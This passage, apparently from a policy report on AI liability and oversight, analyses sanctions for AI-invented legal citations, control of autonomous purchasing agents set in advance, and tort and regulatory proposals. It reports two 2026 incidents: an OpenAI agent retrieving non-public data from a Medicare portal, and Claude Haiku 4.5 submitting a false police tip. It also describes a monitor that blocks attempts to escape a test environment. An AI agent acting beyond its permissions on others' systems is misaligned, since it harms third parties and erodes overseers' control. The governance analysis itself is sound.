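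There is some direct evidence that sanctions failed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) quotes courts that imposed heavier penalties because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct." Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that after a court told an Alabama lawyer about an invented case, the lawyer promised not to do it again and cited more invented cases in the next sentence. But judges don't see the lawyers whom sanctions did deter. A lawyer who read about *Mata*, looked up every case and found before filing that two did not exist would not appear in a database of fake citations.

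Also, most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves. They have no licence to lose, may never have heard of *Mata*, and often can't afford the commercial databases that would let them check citations. For lawyers alone, the American count was 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. Sanctions should influence lawyers most, yet their entries grew as fast as anyone's. At the least, three years of embarrassing headlines and fines of a few thousand dollars did not offset the spread of the technology.

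Charlotin attributes the recent decline largely to better AI models and tools. Liu and colleagues found, however, that newer models don't always invent fewer citations. They gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that was invented fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Their data end there, so they don't contradict Charlotin's explanation for 2026, when newer models were in use.

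The errors may also be getting harder to see. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir cites, someone had relied on a real case for a point it does not support. Somebody has to read the case to find this kind of error, because looking up the name will only confirm that the case exists. Software helps only partly. The best checker that Liu and colleagues tested found 84% of the planted errors in their benchmark, but judging by its overall score, about three in five of its alarms were false. If lawyers and courts get better at catching invented cases but still miss misdescribed ones, the count will fall without filings becoming more accurate.

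Charlotin doesn't regard the number of cases as high, and it is tiny compared with the millions of filings that courts receive each year. That may be right for the invented cases that courts catch, but the number they miss is unknown.

### What the comparison can show

| | Driver assistance | Algorithmic trading | Legal citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owed the duty | The driver, and the manufacturer for design and warnings | The trading firm | Whoever signed the filing |
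| How breaches came to light | A crash, then data that the company often held | Losses and price swings within minutes | An opponent or judge looked up the case |
| Sanction | Probation for Uber's safety driver; $243 million against Tesla, under appeal | $12 million for Knight, £61.6 million for Citigroup, besides their trading losses | From a reminder to suspension; median payment $3,000 |
| Did conduct change? | Uber changed its tests; drivers answer alarms, but may not watch the road more | Firms have limits and stop functions, with gaps | New decisions fell in 2026, for uncertain reasons |

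These cases can't prove that any sanction worked. They are famous because something went wrong, and firms that supervised their systems well left no court record. Nobody assigned sanctions at random, and the technology changed at the same time as the penalties. The new citation rules could provide better evidence, because Florida has adopted one while other states are still considering theirs. Researchers could compare how often invented citations appear in each state before and after adoption, ideally by checking a random sample of filings instead of relying on judges to notice them.

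Compliance did not closely track how easy a breach was to detect. Citing an invented case is the easiest of these breaches to detect, since anyone with a legal database can check a citation in a minute, yet hundreds of lawyers have done it. Easy detection did make the sanctions quick. The court in *Mata* punished the lawyers less than four months after the filing, whereas the Key Largo verdict came more than six years after the crash. But a lawyer who expects to save hours on every brief may still be willing to risk a quick $3,000 sanction.

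The duty-holder's wealth fits the cases better, mainly because wealthier duty-holders also had more power to change the system. Uber could put a second person in the car, and Tesla could update two million vehicles. Vasquez could only have paid more attention, which the experiments on supervision suggest is the hardest thing to sustain. But Knight's case shows that having money at stake did not guarantee compliance.

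Precise duties helped wherever the law could specify something to build. An inspector can ask a trading firm to cancel all its test orders and watch whether it does. There is no equivalent test for "remain attentive", so makers of driver-assistance systems have had to measure a substitute, such as pressure on the steering wheel. But people can also learn from a precise requirement what they can get away with. Drivers learned to nudge the wheel, Citigroup's trader clicked past 711 lines of warnings, and the lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee deleted his quotation marks. A precise duty works only as well as its measure reflects actual supervision, so a regulator has to keep checking whether people have found a way to satisfy it without supervising anything.

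## Who can control agents that act without step-by-step approval?

Trading firms stopped approving individual orders long ago and now rely on limits they set in advance. AI agents are putting many other businesses in the same position, because an agent is useful mainly when it can take hundreds of steps without approval.

Suppose a hotel chain uses an agent to compare prices, pick suppliers and place 400 orders a day for linen, food and cleaning products, averaging €500 each. If the purchasing manager spent three minutes checking each order, the checks would take 20 hours a day, the work of two and a half people, and the chain would save little by using an agent. If she read a report every Friday instead, the agent could place 2,000 orders before anyone looked, and suppliers would already have delivered many of them.

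Hiring more people to approve orders might not help much either. The experiments on automation bias suggest that if 99% of the orders are right, many approvers would soon click "approve" without thinking.

### The kind of control that Article 14 presupposes

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to override or stop a high-risk system. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that rules like this are based on an older kind of system, one with identifiable points where a person can step in. The tumour system has such a point, because the doctor sees its output before the patient goes home. An agent instead produces a stream of small actions that may each matter little but can together do serious damage.

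Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of messages an hour. If she approved every reply, she would be doing much of the work herself. If she only looked at overall patterns, she could easily miss a single message that revealed unpublished results. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly think the Act as a whole assumes that a system has clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk once it is in use, and they think an agent has neither.

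The argument is stronger against the usual way of carrying out Article 14 than against its text, which doesn't require anyone to approve each action. Baum and colleagues themselves think a different form of oversight would arguably comply. Article 14 doesn't apply to the hotel chain's agent, since purchasing is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. The chain's duties to control its agent come mainly from negligence law, its contracts and its directors' duties.

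### Control in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that people exercise much of their control before the agent starts. The person responsible sets rules, limits, values and conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back. The agent then works alone within them. Afterwards, the person inspects the records and revises the rules. The idea builds on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise automated machines, in which they plan the task, teach it to the machine, monitor, intervene and learn from the result. The more the machine does, the less a person can monitor it without losing the benefit of automation, so more of the control has to come from planning, teaching and learning.

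Managers delegate to employees in much the same way. But an employee picks up the firm's expectations from colleagues, and her manager can ask whether she has understood them. A firm can't count on either with an agent, so it has to write down things it would never need to tell a person. For example, it would have to specify that a chemical for the hotel pools must suit the dosing equipment, which an experienced buyer would know even if told only to cut costs.

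For the purchasing agent, control in advance could consist of five measures:

- **Permissions.** The agent may buy supplies from 60 approved companies. It may not sign leases or change a supplier's bank details.
- **Spending limits.** It may spend up to €5,000 per order and €20,000 per supplier per day.
- **Restricted access.** It can read stock records and price lists, but not payroll or guest data.
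- **Automated monitoring.** A separate program compares each order with current stock and past prices.
- **Conditions for stopping.** Ordering stops if the program flags three orders within an hour, and a person has to restart it.

If 5% of orders exceed a limit or involve a new supplier, the manager has 20 orders a day to approve, which takes her one hour instead of 20 hours. The limits also stop faulty orders faster than she could. Suppose a fault makes the agent repeat a €500 towel order every second. If she notices after ten minutes, the chain has already ordered €300,000 of unwanted towels. The limit per supplier stops the orders after 40 seconds, at €20,000. But the limit must be able to block orders, which Knight Capital's limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up could not do.

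AI companies use similar measures on their own models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

Limits are much better at stopping an agent from doing too much than at making it do the job well. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. No single sale was disastrous, but the machine lost money within a month. With better models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO", the results in Anthropic's offices improved substantially. But at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more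 than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. A list of permitted goods would have prevented the fish order. A spending limit doesn't prevent a long series of small, bad deals, so someone has to check the totals promptly.

### Dividing the duties

No statute divides these tasks for purchasing agents. The table is based on the principle that a duty should fall on whoever can carry it out most cheaply.

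| Measure | Manufacturer | Operator (the hotel chain) | User (the purchasing manager) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Build settings that the agent cannot change | Choose the goods and suppliers | Assign only tasks within the settings |
| Spending limits | Make them block an order, not just raise a warning | Set the amounts and review them | State a budget for each task |
| Restricted access | Supply the agent with minimal access by default | Give it an account of its own | Never lend it her password |
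| Automated monitoring | Provide full logs, and warn customers of faults found elsewhere | Name someone to receive alerts, with time to act on them | Report strange orders |
| Conditions for stopping | Build a stop that also deals with orders in progress | Choose the conditions and test the stop | Stop the agent when she sees a fault |

The chain, as the operator, has the most to decide because only it knows what it normally buys. The manager's duty is narrow, and it would be unfair to blame her for an order she never saw if it was within the limits.

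Suppose the agent switches to a cheaper pool chemical that doesn't suit the chain's equipment, and a guest is burned. Baum and colleagues distinguish four places where control in advance can fail (specification, translation, compliance and inspection), and each points to a different responsible party. The chain may never have specified that the chemical must suit the equipment. Or it may have done so, but whoever set up the agent translated the requirement badly into settings. If the setting was correct and the agent didn't comply, suspicion falls on the manufacturer. If the wrong chemical had been in the order log for three weeks, someone at the chain failed to inspect the log. The records should allow an investigator to tell these cases apart, so the chain needs to keep old versions of its rules as well as the orders.

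Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that a responsible director could not approve an agent without limiting its authority and keeping the power to revoke it. Their reasoning is close to the Learned Hand test, because the burden of these precautions is small compared with the harm an agent can do at scale. They also believe that staff in most organisations already use agents without approval, and that directors ought to know about it. They give no figures for this unapproved use, and they are promoting their own system for registering agents. But a firm can't limit an agent it doesn't know it has, so an inventory of agents is a sensible first step.

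### Two incidents in 2026

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days later. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information.

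OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days after the breach. It took up to 54 days to record the incident and at least 29 more to tell the agency. If a law had required a report within three days of discovery, the email would have arrived by 15 August, 57 days after the breach. A deadline that runs only from discovery also gives a company a reason not to look for incidents. A law that requires reporting therefore also needs to require detection, for example by making companies check within a day any action an agent has taken on somebody else's system.

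The report must also reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia first saw the email in a daily sweep almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The government's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), describes the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure as inadequate. It also criticises the government, whose procedures were designed for malicious attacks and not for novel incidents of this kind.

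The second incident began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police called the 81-day delay unacceptable.

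Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) names no organisations, but its cases include one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic considered the impact of all the cases minimal, notified each agency involved, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Suspending access is a control applied in advance, and it would have been more useful in this case than a quick report, because a model that is free to pick its own tasks on random websites will eventually pick one that matters to someone.

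The police could hardly have worked out on their own that the tip came from an AI system, since people send false tips too. Only the developer had the records. PM&C observes more generally that AI developers have the best view of how their models behave. The harm was also small both times. A duty like the one in Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers only serious incidents involving high-risk systems, would probably have missed both cases. But requiring a report of every odd thing an agent does would overwhelm the authorities with trivial reports. A workable rule might be to require a report of any action an agent takes without permission on someone else's system.

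### What governments did next

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of the review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the government's plans for a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that breach safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models, or don't report incidents "rapidly". The government wants to introduce the legislation in 2027.

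So far these are only plans. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date, and the relevant one asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. The breach made the proposal more urgent but did not prompt it. On 18 September, when the Prime Minister's office had apparently not yet heard about the portal, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) described a consultation that already included a duty to report "rogue AI" incidents.

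Another recommendation is to explore protections for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) compares such protections with existing Australian rules that restrict how the government may use certain information about cyber incidents. Protecting the report itself makes sense, but the protection should not extend to the underlying failure, or a company could escape the consequences of poor monitoring by reporting the incident.

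The review also suggests a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough" (Guardian, quoted in Bot Mutiny). But the proposed offence applies to the company, so the usual punishment would still be a fine unless the final law also covers individual managers.

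OpenAI's strategy chief apologised to Australia's parliament in October and described new internal measures, which the company had adopted without waiting for a law, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled people about safety. If the case reaches judgment, it could do much to define adequate monitoring of agents.

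### Negligence with stronger duties

Neither incident caused much loss that anyone could claim in damages, so civil liability would have been light under any rule. Civil liability matters more when an agent injures someone, as with the burned hotel guest. In each of the two incidents, a single company had developed the agent, run it and given it its task, but for the purchasing agent the law has to choose whether to hold the chain or the manufacturer liable.

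One answer is to keep negligence law and expect more care from the people who use and build agents. Under Herbosch's approach, a court would ask whether it was reasonable to let the agent buy pool chemicals unchecked, even if nobody could have predicted this particular order. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) warn in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* that developers who don't follow the industry's leading safety practices may greatly increase their exposure to liability.

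The guest must still identify a precaution that somebody should have taken, and two companies hold the evidence. Ramakrishnan's proposal to infer negligence from a clear malfunction might well cover the breach of the Medicare portal. Buying the wrong chemical is a less obvious malfunction, so for ordinary mistakes like that the guest would need logs and specified duties like those in the table.

### Strict liability for developers

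In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, which would make developers strictly liable for the resulting harm. Weil worries that courts applying negligence tend to ask only whether a developer skipped a known precaution, when the more useful precaution may be one nobody has invented yet or a decision not to release the model.

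Strict liability is weakest where the potential harm is largest, because no company can pay for a catastrophe. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. Suppose an agent's failure causes €1 million of harm but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing €100 billion, which the developer could never pay. The expected harm from that outcome is €100 million. If a court adds this sum to the award, the developer has a reason to prevent the catastrophe while it can still pay. The logic is sound, but the size of the award depends almost entirely on the 1 in 1,000 estimate. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the extra award should be €1 million, and a court would have very little evidence for choosing between the two estimates.

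Strict liability on the developer alone would be a poor fit for the purchasing agent. The developer may have thousands of customers and know nothing about their swimming pools, while the chain could easily have required approval for chemical purchases. A rule that made a careless operator pay first, as Guerra and colleagues propose for robots, would deal with most of this problem.

### Employer-style liability for whoever uses the agent

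If a human buyer had carelessly ordered the wrong chemical, the chain would normally be vicariously liable to the guest. Several scholars would extend this rule to software. In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2023) proposes treating a company as an algorithm's employer if the company has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits from it.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case cited by Blycha and colleagues, the airline argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. California has since barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American court let a claim proceed on the theory that a company selling AI for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. Liability may therefore reach the supplier as well as the business that uses the system.

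There are good reasons to make the chain pay for a fault in the model, even though this seems harsh when the chain could neither inspect nor repair it. The guest had even less influence over the model, and knows who runs the hotel. The chain chose to use the agent and profits from it, and a large chain can probably negotiate a contract that requires the manufacturer to repay it for such faults. A family with one guesthouse has to accept the manufacturer's terms, so a statutory right to recover the money would be fairer.

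Blycha and colleagues raise a different worry about strict liability for operators, which is that businesses may not use agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure the exposure. Setting limits in advance partly addresses this, because an insurer can more easily price cover for an agent limited to spending €20,000 a day per supplier than for one with no limit. But a spending limit doesn't cap the cost of an injury, and some insurers have been excluding AI risks altogether.

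### The SAFE AI Act draft

The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress combines liability with direct supervision of developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer, so it is a long way from becoming law. The bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

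The liability rule would fit a case like the Medicare breach, since nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agent to enter the portal. Whether it fits the pool chemical case is less clear. The agent did what the chain had asked by finding a cheaper product, so lawyers could argue at length about whether the purchase was "unintended".

The evaluators may be the more valuable part of the draft, if the government can find qualified people. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments can easily supply the technical expertise to oversee agents. The Australian Computer Society raised the same doubt about Australia's plans, asking "Where are those people in the plan?", according to Information Age. An evaluator who understands less than the company's own staff may approve whatever they present. But even a few competent people with access to internal logs could see things that no outside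 inspector can. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, so an evaluator with access to those records could have told the Australian government four weeks before the company did.
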